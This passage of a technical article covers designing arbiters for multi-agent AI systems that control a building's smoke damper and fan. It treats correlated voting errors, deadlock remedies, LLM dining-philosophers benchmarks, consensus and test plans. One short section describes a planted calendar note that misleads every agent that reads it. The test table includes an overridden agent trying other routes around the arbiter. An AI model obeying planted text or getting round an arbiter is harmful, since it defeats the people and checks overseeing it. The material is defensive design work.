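A designer can also accept that errors are correlated and set the number of votes required according to how much harm each kind of error does. Li and Hai tested this by estimating each model's error rates on half of the items and choosing vote thresholds for the other half. These thresholds reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even when the calculation treated the voters as independent. Including the measured correlations increased the reduction to about 16%.

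Most of the benefit came from weighing how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which any designer can do without measuring correlations. But the threshold only determines which mistakes to accept. For committees made of repeated samples from one model, the whole method reduced the loss by only 2%, because the samples nearly always voted the same way.

The earlier comparison of 1-of-3, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 voting assumed that the smoke agents make errors independently. If they always made the same mistakes, all three rules would miss 5% of fires and close the damper in 2% of steam incidents, as a single agent would.

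Shared errors can even make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. In Li and Hai's example, nine voters are more likely to err together on bad proposals than on good ones. Approval by all nine is then weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by eight, because complete agreement may mean that something has misled everyone. An arbiter therefore shouldn't switch off a backup detector just because every agent reports no smoke.

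### Causes that accuracy tests miss

All these correlations come from tests in which the models ran normally and nobody tried to deceive them. A committee could do well in such tests and still have a single point of failure.

A provider outage can disable every agent that uses the provider's models. In Zhang's trading system, the connection to Claude failed on 23 and 24 November 2026. The rule that combined the models' advice kept working with Gemini and DeepSeek. If all three sources had been versions of Claude, the rule would have had no advice to combine. Ron and colleagues state that their experiment did not cover outages, so their results can't be used to assess this risk.

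Three voting agents should each use a different provider. Suppose three smoke agents vote on whether to close a damper, closing it takes two votes, and two of the agents share a provider. If that provider fails and the arbiter counts missing votes as votes against closing, the remaining agent can't close the damper alone. If the arbiter counts them as votes to close, the damper stays shut for the whole outage and the air goes stale. With three providers, two agents keep working when one provider fails. But if the providers all rent servers from the same cloud company, an outage there could stop all three agents.

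A shared prompt can make different models fail in the same way. If a developer told all three smoke agents to ignore readings below 5%, when the correct threshold is 0.5%, models from three families would all follow the instruction and miss the early stages of a fire. An accuracy test might not reveal the mistake if the same developer used the 5% threshold to decide the correct answers.

A planted document can mislead every agent that reads it. In the earlier example, a false calendar note about detector tests could lead all three agents to ignore a real alarm. Ordinary test cases would not include the note, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the agents could resist it. At least one agent should read only its detector, with no access to calendars, email or the web.

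The designer can find such causes by listing what each agent depends on. Here is an example for three smoke agents under 2-of-3 voting.

| Dependency | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A | B | C |
| Cloud company | X | X | Y |
| Prompt | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Smoke detector | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Building calendar | Reads it | Reads it | No access |

A fault in anything two agents share can decide the vote, so the fault test needs a row each for the cloud company, the prompt and the calendar. The calendar is the easiest to fix, because a smoke agent doesn't need to read it. Moving one agent to a third cloud company would fix the shared hosting. The prompt is harder, because separate authors can misread the same requirements, as Knight and Leveson's programmers may have done. The detector wired to the motor doesn't use a prompt, so it would still close the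 damper if the agents' prompts were wrong.

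## Finding where the system can get stuck

Even when every component works, a system can fail because its controllers wait for one another or keep undoing one another's work. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) sorts 944 problem reports from 21 software projects. Users described tasks that repeated in a loop without finishing, a program that kept running after an agent had signalled the end, and a group of agents that timed out because it competed for resources with other coding sessions.

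### The four conditions for deadlock

Suppose the damper's duct also has a fan, and two agents need both. The air-quality agent's plan runs the fan at full speed with the damper 80% open, while the energy agent's plan runs it at low speed with the damper 10% open. Each agent reserves an actuator before using it and starts only when it has both. If the air-quality agent reserves the fan just as the energy agent reserves the damper, each waits for the other indefinitely.

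Computer science textbooks list four conditions for a deadlock. All four must hold, so removing any one prevents it.

| Condition | In the example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one agent at a time can hold the fan or the damper | Agents reserve nothing and send requests to one program that sets both |
| Hold and wait | Each agent keeps one actuator while it waits for the other | An agent gets both actuators or neither |
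| No forced release | Nothing can take an actuator from the agent that holds it | The arbiter takes the damper from the energy agent |
| Circular wait | The air-quality agent waits for the energy agent, which waits for the air-quality agent | Every agent reserves the fan before the damper |

The smoke agent should not have to reserve anything, because the response to a fire can't wait for another agent to finish. Its command should override every reservation.

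The default action limits the harm from this deadlock but can also add to it. Neither agent sends a command while it waits, so the damper closes by default. If the fan's default is to keep its last speed, it may then push air against the closed damper. Designers should therefore choose the defaults of connected actuators together. Here the fan should stop before the damper closes.

### Other ways to get stuck

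Several other failures look like deadlock from the outside because a controller's plan never takes effect. They need different remedies, and engineers can usually tell them apart by checking the arbiter's log.

| Failure | On the damper and fan | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Each agent holds one actuator and waits for the other | Two unanswered requests, then nothing |
| Livelock | Both agents give up, wait ten seconds and reserve the same actuators again | Many reservations but no completed plan |
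| Starvation | The air-quality agent's plan always goes first, and the energy agent's never runs | Completed plans, all from one agent |
| Oscillation | The damper swings between 10% and 80% | Commands that take effect and are soon reversed |
| Vote without a result | Three agents vote for three different fan speeds | One vote for each speed and no winner |

An alarm that goes off when commands stop would detect the deadlock and the livelock in the table but miss the starvation and the oscillation. Counting how many plans each agent completes is better.

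Livelock can arise even when agents respond sensibly to each other's changes. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two numbers that also applies to the damper and fan. Suppose both start at 80%. One agent must set the fan to half the damper's percentage, and another must set the damper to half the fan's. If the fan agent works first, the fan ends at 40% and the damper at 20%. If they work at the same time and each corrects its setting whenever the other's changes, both settings keep halving and neither agent finishes.

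The remedy is to rank the two agents before they start. The higher-ranked agent ignores the other's changes, while the lower-ranked one corrects its own work when necessary. The fan then stays at 40%, and the damper agent makes one correction, to 20%.

### When two rankings disagree

A fixed ranking needs no reservations, but it can still cause a deadlock if the designer ranks the agents separately for each actuator. Suppose the air-quality agent ranks first for the fan, which supplies fresh air, and the energy agent ranks first for the damper, which lets heat escape. Each agent then gets control of one actuator, and if each waits until it controls both, neither plan starts.

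If the agents don't wait, the fan runs at full speed against a damper that is only 10% open, a combination neither agent requested. Testing each arbiter on every possible input would find no fault, because each applies its own ranking correctly. Using the same ranking for both actuators solves the problem.

Longer loops are harder to notice. A designer can look for them by listing everything that can wait and drawing an arrow from each item to whatever it waits for. Any closed loop of arrows is a possible deadlock. The drawing should include people and information as well as actuators. For example, the energy agent might wait for the building manager's approval, the manager for a report from the coordinating agent, and the coordinating agent for an estimate from the energy agent. A list of reserved actuators would not reveal this loop, because none of the three has reserved an actuator.

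### Comparing the remedies

Having every agent reserve actuators in the same order prevents deadlock with almost no overhead. If the designer numbers the actuators and every agent reserves them in ascending order, an agent can only wait for an actuator with a higher number than any it holds. The numbers therefore rise along any chain of waiting agents, so the chain can't loop back to its start. But each agent has to know in advance which actuators it will need, and Lyu and colleagues point out that AI agents often work out their plans as they go. If the fan has a lower number than the damper, an agent that holds the damper and then discovers it needs the fan must release the damper and start again.

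Giving an agent all the actuators its plan needs at the same time, or none of them, prevents deadlock because no agent holds one actuator while it waits for another. *HeraSys* (2026), a system that schedules work for several groups of language-model agents, allocates resources in a single step for this reason. Agents must know their needs in advance, and plans that need many actuators may wait indefinitely. If each actuator is free half the time, independently of the others, two actuators are both free 25% of the time, but six are all free only 1.6% of the time.

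Ageing prevents starvation by raising a request's priority the longer it waits. *HeraSys* leaves ageing as an optional extension and relies on measures such as a minimum share for long jobs, which reduce starvation but don't rule it out. For the damper, the priority gained through ageing should be capped so that an old request to save heat never outranks a smoke command.

Forced release works even when agents don't know what they will need. A program detects when agents are waiting for one another in a loop, chooses one to give up what it holds, reverses that agent's changes and restarts it. Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. The agents locked whatever they read or changed, and they deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. Deadlocks were frequent because the agents read widely at the start. Several agents can hold read locks on the same item,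 but none can change it until the others release theirs.

The restarts cancelled out most of the benefit of working in parallel. With the faulty software version described earlier, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds and one lost all its work. They took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when they worked one after the other.

Lyu and colleagues' own method ranks the agents at launch and lets them work at the same time. When a higher-ranked agent changes something a lower-ranked agent has read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides what to correct. The method took 32.8 seconds in the same case, and across the ten pairs it was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn. But in 5 of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

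Forced release also works only for actions that the system can reverse. Lyu and colleagues' system delays irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

Timeouts need no central program. Each agent gives up after a while, releases what it holds and tries again. If both agents wait the same time before retrying, they can keep colliding, which turns the deadlock into a livelock. Suppose instead that each picks a delay of 1 to 10 whole seconds at random, and that reserving both actuators takes less than a second. They collide again only if they pick the same number, and the probability of that is 10%. The probability of three such collisions in a row is 0.1%.

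Retrying works less well when many agents compete. With 16 agents writing to one shared entry, Khan puts the chance that an attempt fails at 85.6%. If attempts are independent, an agent has a 54% chance (1 − 0.856⁵) of succeeding within five tries and needs 20 tries to reach 95%. Real conflicts come in bursts, so Khan advises allowing at least twice as many tries.

For the damper and fan, granting whole plans is the simplest choice because there are only two actuators and the agents know they need both. Forced release works better for agents that discover their needs along the way, as long as their actions can be reversed. Random delays are most useful when the agents don't share an arbiter.

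### Language models as dining philosophers

The standard example of deadlock is the dining-philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, February 2026) tested five language models on the dining philosophers problem. In each run, copies of one model controlled all five philosophers. At each step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. A run lasted up to 30 steps and counted as a deadlock if nobody could eat or if the philosophers ran out of time before eating enough meals. For comparison, another set of philosophers chose their moves at random.

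| Model | Runs of each kind | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns | Meals per step when all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 0% | 0.30 |

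Random moves led to the fewest deadlocks when all the philosophers acted at once, probably because they rarely all did the same thing. But three of the models produced more meals, so random moves were not better overall. With so few runs, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random moves could be due to chance.

Taking turns prevented deadlock for three of the models but not for Claude Opus 4.5 or Grok 4.1. In its failed runs, Claude waited about 36% of the time. Its philosophers each held on to one fork without getting a second, and eventually ran out of time.

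Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all acting at once | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% |
| Ordering rule: even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered ones the left | 20 | 0% |
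| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 20 | 0% |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% |

A deadlock requires every philosopher to hold the fork on the same side, and the ordering rule prevents this. The rule also produced the most meals of any test with five philosophers, 0.73 per step, but distributed them less evenly than any other condition.

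One round of messages probably failed because the philosophers all announced their plans at once and could not revise them before moving. Three rounds let them do so, but required four to five times as many model calls. The ordering rule added only a paragraph to the instructions.

Even with no deadlocks in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 16%. A designer should therefore have a program enforce the order instead of relying on the model to follow it.

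Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, but their results don't rule out an effect of the model. They tested most of the changes on only one model, and under the same protocol GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) tested newer models on a version in which five philosophers took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. Over 30 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked 10% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% and GPT-5.4 53%. Because the rules differed, these figures can't show whether models have improved since February, but the newer models clearly still deadlocked.

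The June test also included a smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, which deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored nearly as well as Claude, because the scoring rewarded philosophers for avoiding deadlock whether or not they ate. A designer who measures only deadlocks could make the same mistake, because agents can avoid deadlock by never reserving anything.

### Refusing every conflicting request

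An arbiter that is too cautious can also leave agents stuck. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, refusing every conflicting request kept most agents from getting through a doorway. Chen and colleagues compared five rules, giving six agents 24 steps to reach their goals. The table gives the results of 24 runs for each rule, including the share of agents that tried and failed to move at least eight times in a row, a rough measure of starvation.

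| Rule | Agents that reached their goal | Agents blocked at least eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all conflicting requests | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| Order of arrival | 89.58% | 4.17% |
| Fixed ranking | 91.67% | 7.64% |
| Random ranking | 90.28% | 6.94% |
| Rotating ranking | 88.89% | 8.33% |

Refusal can create a livelock. If two agents request the same square and the arbiter refuses both, they may make the same requests at the next step. In another task, four agents had to visit a shared square and return home. None finished under refusal, while all four finished under every other rule.

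The four rules that picked a winner all avoided most of this, with only small differences among them. Long waits still occurred under random and rotating rankings, though these sound fairer than a fixed one. The runs were too short to measure starvation over hours or days.

The agents in these trials followed a simple script that always took a shortest path. A language model might step aside after a few refusals, so refusal could do less harm in practice. But it could just as easily repeat itself, as Claude's philosophers did when they kept waiting.

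### Agents that have to reach agreement

Agents that negotiate can run out of time even if none of them objects to the outcome. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50 (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, March 2026). Each agent started with its own number but had no reason to prefer it. The agents exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds and could stop early if two-thirds voted to. Agreement was valid if they all held the same number and one of them had started with it.

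Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, although every agent was cooperative. In most of the failed runs, the group ran out of time. Success fell from 46.6% of runs with four agents to 33.3% with 16. The models were small, and more capable ones might do much better, since Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%.

Warning Qwen3-14B in the prompt that some agents might be malicious also lowered its success rate, from 75.4% to 59.1%. When Berdoz and colleagues added agents that really were malicious, those agents mostly caused delay. Groups reached agreement less often but seldom settled on an invalid result.

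A follow-up in June, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), combined the models with an older algorithm. It used 15 cooperative agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Before each agent made its next proposal, a program removed a set number of the highest and lowest proposals that agent had received. Agreement rose from 60% to 100% of runs with no malicious agents, and from 20% to 100% with four. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the malicious agents always proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A more careful attacker could avoid the filter by proposing numbers in the middle of the range.

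This task doesn't need negotiation. Any number will do, so a program could take the middle of the agents' starting numbers and finish in one step. Negotiation is more useful when the agents have different aims, but those differences can also cause them to get stuck.

In October, for *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and offered each one 20 pence if everyone chose its preferred colour, 15 pence if everyone chose the other colour and nothing otherwise. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160, though they played under a wider range of conditions.

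More rounds would rarely have helped. Most successful games ended within 30 of the 50 rounds, while many failed ones settled into a stable split, where each agent agrees with most of its neighbours and so has little reason to change, even though the whole network is divided. When Jones and colleagues arranged the agents in nine close-knit groups of four, ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in none of 30 games without messages and in 18 of 30 when neighbours could message each other.

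A designer therefore needs a rule for ending a stalled negotiation. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses majority voting and breaks ties by the agents' confidence. If the debate ends without consensus, a person receives a report of the most confident votes. For the damper, a fixed order of preference would break ties more safely, because an overconfident agent can't influence it.

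### Why agreement needs a deadline or randomness

Better models would reduce these failures, but no model could rule them out. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that participants following fixed rules can't always be sure of reaching a decision if one of them may stop without warning. The proof assumes that messages can take any length of time and that participants can't use clocks to set time limits. It holds even if every message eventually arrives and no participant has a Byzantine fault, because the others can't tell whether a participant has stopped or is just slow.

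Three smoke agents can illustrate the argument's two parts. Suppose they must agree to open or close the damper, and a unanimous vote always prevails.

1. **Some starting votes leave the outcome open.** Begin with three votes to open and change one vote at a time until all three are to close. At some point, changing one agent's vote must change the outcome. But if that agent stops before sending anything, the other two can't know how it voted and must reach the same decision either way. In at least one of the two cases, the outcome therefore depends on delays as well as votes.
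2. **Delays can keep it open.** For the agents to decide, some agent must take a step that settles the outcome. If that agent stops at that moment, the others still have to decide, but they can't tell which way its step went. Fischer and colleagues use this contradiction to show that some pattern of delays always postpones the decisive step.

Such a pattern may be very unlikely, so the proof doesn't imply that real systems usually get stuck, but a designer still has to change one of the assumptions. Fischer and colleagues suggest making assumptions about timing or accepting a procedure that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

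A deadline is based on the assumption that a working agent will respond in time. If a smoke agent's message is late, the arbiter treats the agent as stopped and continues without it. Sometimes the agent is only slow, which is why a short lease can cause the system to replace a working leader.

Randomness can break a tie without a deadline. If two agents disagree and each tosses a coin to choose its next proposal, they still disagree half the time. The chance that they disagree ten times in a row is less than 0.1%, and the chance that they disagree forever is zero. But no round is guaranteed to end the disagreement, so the damper still needs a deadline in a fire.

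Deadlines are particularly important for AI agents because a language model's response time has no firm upper limit. The robots in *LLM-Foraging* (2026) ask a model where to search next and wait at most 30 seconds. If the answer is late, unreadable or not on the list of permitted actions, an ordinary program chooses instead, so the robots keep working when the model fails. The damper would need a much shorter limit in a fire.

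### How each rule stalls

Any of the five rules can leave the system stuck. The releases below don't depend on the stuck agents' cooperation.

| Rule | How it stalls | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A low-ranked agent starves, or separate rankings give two agents one actuator each | Ageing with a ceiling below safety commands; one ranking for whole plans |
| Layering | Opposing signals cancel out, or two controllers keep taking over from each other | A module that detects inactivity and starts a new action; a separate condition for handing control back |
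| Voting | The vote ties, no option wins enough support, or votes don't arrive | A fixed order of preference for ties; a deadline followed by the default action |
| Designated authority | The leader crashes, or candidates keep splitting the vote for a new one | An expiring lease; random delays between elections; the default action in the meantime |
| Escalation | The person doesn't answer, or disputes arrive faster than anyone can settle them | A deadline followed by the default action; a limit on how many disputes each agent can escalate |

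## Combining the rules and testing the result

When one rule stalls, another can often settle the conflict. Working systems therefore usually apply several rules in sequence, each settling the conflicts it suits and passing the rest to the next. Designers need to plan this sequence, because every stage takes time and the same conflict may end differently depending on which stage settles it.

### Choosing a rule for each conflict

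The designer can take the conflicts found on paper and ask four questions about each, in this order:

1. Is there a safe state? If so, a command for that state should prevail, preferably through a circuit that doesn't depend on any agent. This question comes first because a safe state limits the harm from mistakes elsewhere in the scheme.
2. Are the controllers redundant or specialised? Redundant controllers can vote or stand in for one another, while specialised ones need a ranking.
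3. How long is the deadline? A deadline of seconds rules out people and often language models too.
4. Can the action be undone? If not, the arbiter has to settle the dispute before the action starts.

| Conflict | Safe state | Controllers | Deadline | Can be undone | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke command against a request for air | Closed | Specialised | Seconds | Yes | Fixed priority for closing, backed by a wired detector |
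| Smoke agent against extraction agent | None | Specialised | Seconds | Yes | Separate equipment for each job, or a ranking chosen by a very reliable sensor |
| Three smoke agents that disagree | Closed | Redundant | Seconds | Yes | Two-of-three vote, with a missing vote counted as "close" |
| Unverified agent against a physical limit | Any recoverable state | Specialised | Seconds | Only before the limit | Layering, with a monitor and a simple controller that override the agent |
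| Two copies of a coordinating agent | Closed | Redundant | Minutes | Yes | Designated authority, with leases and command numbers |
| Fresh air against heat | Either position, for a while | Specialised | Minutes | Yes | Fixed priority, or a person where the designer can't rank the two |
| Keeping or deleting a customer's record | Keep it | Either | Hours | No | Escalation, with the deletion on hold until a person approves it |

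The table has no row for an action that can't wait, can't be undone and has no safe alternative. No rule for settling conflicts makes such an action safe, so the designer has to change the equipment or keep the agents away from it.

### A smart-home system with four stages

The system in *S5-SHB Agent*, from March 2026, stacks its rules in a fixed order. Seven of its ten agents are specialists in safety, health, security, privacy, energy, climate and maintenance. The other three interpret residents' requests, detect anomalies and arbitrate. Each agent has a rank between 0 and 1. When two agents send different commands to the same device, the system goes through up to four stages:

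1. If one command comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model reads both commands, the sensor data, the residents' preferences and the agents' ranks and past scores, and picks a command.
3. If the model fails, the agent with the higher score wins. The score is 0.6 times a learned score plus 0.4 times the agent's rank.
4. If scoring fails too, the higher-ranked agent wins.

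Below the agents, firmware (software built into the devices) responds to smoke and gas without waiting for them. Its thresholds include a smoke reading of 0.3 and 50 parts per million of carbon monoxide. The firmware is essential because the agents run only every 20 seconds, so smoke could spread for that long before a model started to evaluate it.

Suppose the room is damp on a cold evening. The energy agent commands the damper to 10%, and the climate agent commands 80% to dry the air. The firmware does nothing because there is no smoke, and the safety agent has sent no command, so the dispute passes to the language model. The residents have said they prefer to save heat, so the model picks 10%.

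Suppose the model's provider has an outage. The third stage uses each agent's learned score, which is its acceptance rate multiplied by one minus half its conflict rate. The conflict rates below are invented, and both agents have an acceptance rate of 100%.

| Agent | Rank | Conflict rate | Learned score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.6 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Climate | 0.5 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.77 |

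The climate agent wins, and the damper opens to 80%. If the scores are also unavailable, the energy agent wins on rank and the damper returns to 10%. Each outage changes the outcome, although the room and the residents' wishes stay the same.

The learned score can also penalize an agent for disagreeing with others even when it was right, because only the conflict rate separates the agents when nearly every command is accepted. The later stages help only when the model fails to answer, so they don't correct a wrong answer.

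Residents can shift some ranks with two sliders. At one end of the security slider, the security agent's rank reaches 1.0, equal to the safety agent's and above the arbitration agent's 0.95, although the paper states that the safety and arbitration agents stay above every adjustable agent. The safety agent still wins its disputes because the first stage depends on which agent is involved, not on rank. But the energy and climate agents tie at 0.55 three-quarters of the way along the comfort slider, and the formula for the last stage doesn't specify how to break a tie.

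### What an acceptance rate measures

The system accepted 99% to 100% of the agents' decisions across four versions of Google's Gemini model. It accepted all 3,916 decisions in ten further sessions with one version. Half of those sessions included seven simulated faults, such as smoke, a gas leak and an intruder.

The agents produced usable commands, the digital signatures were valid, and nothing was lost when a fault occurred, which is good evidence that the mechanism works. Before accepting a decision, the system checks whether the agent is registered, whether its signature is valid, whether it has permission, and whether its command conflicts with another. The permission check can't stop much, because every agent has permission to command every device.

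The 100% acceptance rate is not evidence that the right command won. Since the system accepted every decision in the ten sessions, either no commands conflicted or the losing commands also counted as accepted. If a programmer had reversed the ranking by mistake, so that the maintenance agent beat the safety agent, the agents could have sent the same valid messages and the rate could still have been 100%. The agents' median confidence of 0.90 isn't evidence either, because it was their own estimate.

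To find out whether the right command won, a tester needs either cases with known answers or a measure of what happened to the process. Marghalani and colleagues used known answers to score their conflict detector on 203 household rules. Zhan and colleagues checked the outcome on real devices when a scheduled routine tried to dim lights that a resident had just asked to have bright. Their system kept the lights bright in all five trials, but with so few trials, a system that failed 40% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of passing them all.

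*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the process itself. Its language-model agents adjust a hospital ventilator, and a coordinating agent settles conflicts between getting enough oxygen into the blood and protecting the lungs. In severe simulated cases, the patient's blood became dangerously acidic 8% of the time, compared with 37% when the same model worked alone from a few examples. The measure is good, but the model, GPT-4o-mini, is old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

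In a further test, Hao and colleagues removed the agent that protects the lungs. In severe cases, the oxygen score rose from 2,181 to 2,296 but the lung safety score fell from 161 to 68, so measuring only oxygen would have made the removal look like an improvement. Hao and colleagues also want hardware limits, such as pressure valves, to override the agents in any clinical use.

### The complete damper design

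The damper can now have a full scheme. Each source in the table overrides those below it.

| Order | Source | Permitted command | Conflict it settles | If it falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firefighters' panel | Open or close | Firefighters against everything else | Control passes down |
| 2 | Smoke detector wired to the motor | Close, until a person resets it | Smoke against any request for air | The smoke agent is the backup |
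| 3 | Stop button | 40%, set by a simple controller | A person against the agents | Control passes down |
| 4 | Smoke agent | Close | Smoke that the wired detector misses | The arbiter closes the damper and raises an alarm |
| 5 | Energy agent's frost command | 10%, only if the pipe is below 2°C | A freezing pipe against fresh air | Control passes down |
| 6 | Building manager, on freezing days | Any position | Fresh air against heat | 10% for eight minutes, then 80% |
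| 7 | Air-quality agent | 80% | Fresh air against heat on other days | An alarm, and the energy agent's command prevails |
| 8 | Energy agent | 10% | None | Control passes down |
| 9 | Default action | Close | No valid command | Not applicable |

The damper has only one smoke agent, so there is no vote. If it had three, their joint command would enter at the fourth level. The technician's wall panel, which used to bypass the arbiter, now sends its commands to the arbiter at the manager's level.

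The top row comes from fire codes and changes the earlier design, in which nothing outranked the wired detector. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations, in *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, requires such a panel to override every other control in the building, including duct smoke detectors. Firefighters may need to open a damper to clear smoke. Other controls can act only while the panel's switch is set to "auto".

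Codes may also restrict where the agents can run. Fairfax County's *Guidelines for Smoke Control Systems* (2025) accept a building's ordinary automation system for smoke control only if it has a specific safety listing. A home hub running AI agents is unlikely to have one, which is another reason to keep the wired detector separate.

### The time budget

The stages that handle one event share one deadline. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic protection in industry, states that the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final moving part must add up to less than the time between the alarm point and the harm. This must still be true at the end of the equipment's service life, because valves stick and sensors get dirty.

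The fast motor used so far closes a fully open damper in four seconds, but real motors can be much slower. A comparison sheet from Siemens lists about 15 seconds for fire and smoke damper motors from three manufacturers. Dearden suggests allowing for response times to grow by 2% a year in clean equipment and 0.5% in electronics. At 2% a year, compounded over ten years, a 15-second motor slows to 15 × *e*^0.2, or 18.3 seconds. The table also assumes that a new detector takes 3 seconds, the logic 1 second, and each model call 5 seconds, which is the top of the range that Zhan and colleagues report.

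| Route to a closed damper | Detector | Agents | Logic | Motor | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired detector | 3.7 s | None | 1.1 s | 18.3 s | 23 s |
| Smoke agent that reports at once | 3.7 s | 5 s | 1.1 s | 18.3 s | 28 s |
| Smoke agent, then an AI arbiter | 3.7 s | 10 s | 1.1 s | 18.3 s | 33 s |
| Smoke agent that reports every 20 seconds | 3.7 s | 20 s | 1.1 s | 18.3 s | 43 s |

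The wired detector meets the 30-second deadline. The smoke agent can serve as a backup only if it sends a message as soon as it detects smoke, and one more model call would make it late. Even its 28-second response time is uncertain, because there is no firm upper limit on how long a model call takes.

Shutdown time and dirt can also use up the margin. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *System response time* requires the total to include the time needed to shut down running equipment. If the fan needs five seconds to slow before the damper starts to close, the wired route takes 28 seconds and the agent's takes 33. For equipment that may clog, Dearden suggests 7% a year until tests provide a better figure. At that rate, the motor alone would take just over 30 seconds after ten years, so the damper's designer should measure the closing time every year. For comparison, Bellevue's *System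 response time* (2020), a city rule, allows 60 seconds for fans, dampers and doors to reach their positions and for the panel to confirm it.

The default action needs its own check. The damper starts to close after five seconds without a message from the arbiter, so it shuts within about 23 seconds if the arbiter crashes. If the agents stop sending messages instead, their last messages can take 24 seconds to expire, and the damper can take about 43 seconds in total to shut. Both delays are too long, so only the wired detector can protect the room in time.

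The manager's stage has a different time limit, the ten minutes before the air goes stale. The earlier arrangement gave the manager all ten minutes, but the arbiter waits one minute before it prompts the manager. The manager should therefore get eight minutes, which leaves one minute for the damper to open.

The designer should time the whole route as well as its parts, because adding up separate measurements can still give too low a total when agents talk to one another. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment that delayed one model call by a second. A simple two-agent program finished about a second later, but ChatDev, a larger system in which agents write software together, finished 48 seconds later on average. The median delay was about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the average.

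### Six tests before use

Trying every input, as described for the ranked arbiter, tests the logic but not the agents, the network or the people. The following tests cover the whole damper system.

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder simultaneous commands | Sends the three agents' messages within one arbiter cycle, in all six orders | The damper goes to the same position every time |
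| Silence each agent | Stops one agent at a time, without warning | An alarm sounds within 25 seconds; the damper closes if the smoke agent is silent, and otherwise follows the remaining agents |
| Issue plausible wrong commands | Replaces each agent's message with another that it is permitted to send | In smoke, the damper still shuts within 30 seconds; otherwise the worst result is lost heat or stale air, with an alarm before the ten minutes are up |
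| Delay an old command | Holds back the air-quality agent's 80% until its newer "no demand" has arrived | The arbiter rejects the old message and logs why |
| Retry by another route | Lets the overridden energy agent try the wall panel, the phone app and requests to other agents | The damper doesn't move, and every attempt appears in the log |
| Leave the manager's request unanswered | Sends a freezing-day dispute and ignores it, then answers late | The damper holds 10%, opens to 80% on time and ignores the late answer; smoke still closes it throughout |

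The tester should repeat the smoke tests with the wired detector disconnected. Otherwise the detector will close the damper every time and hide any fault in the arbiter. The detector should stay connected for the test in which the smoke agent wrongly reports no smoke, because only the detector can correct that error.

Plausible wrong commands deserve the most attention, because nothing signals that they are wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) separates them from timeouts and malformed data for this reason. A test's expected result must also be achievable. In a table of test scenarios, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the expected result for two agents that agree on a wrong answer as a majority vote or an independent critic catching the error. A majority vote can't catch it in a group of three, because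 those two agents are the majority.

Zhan and colleagues tested delayed commands by restarting an agent and having it repeat a command from before the restart. Their system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired permissions, without rejecting any valid ones. Five trials are more convincing here than they would be for a language model's judgement, because an ordinary program compares the version numbers. They allowed for agents crashing but not for an attacker controlling one, so the result doesn't cover forged messages.

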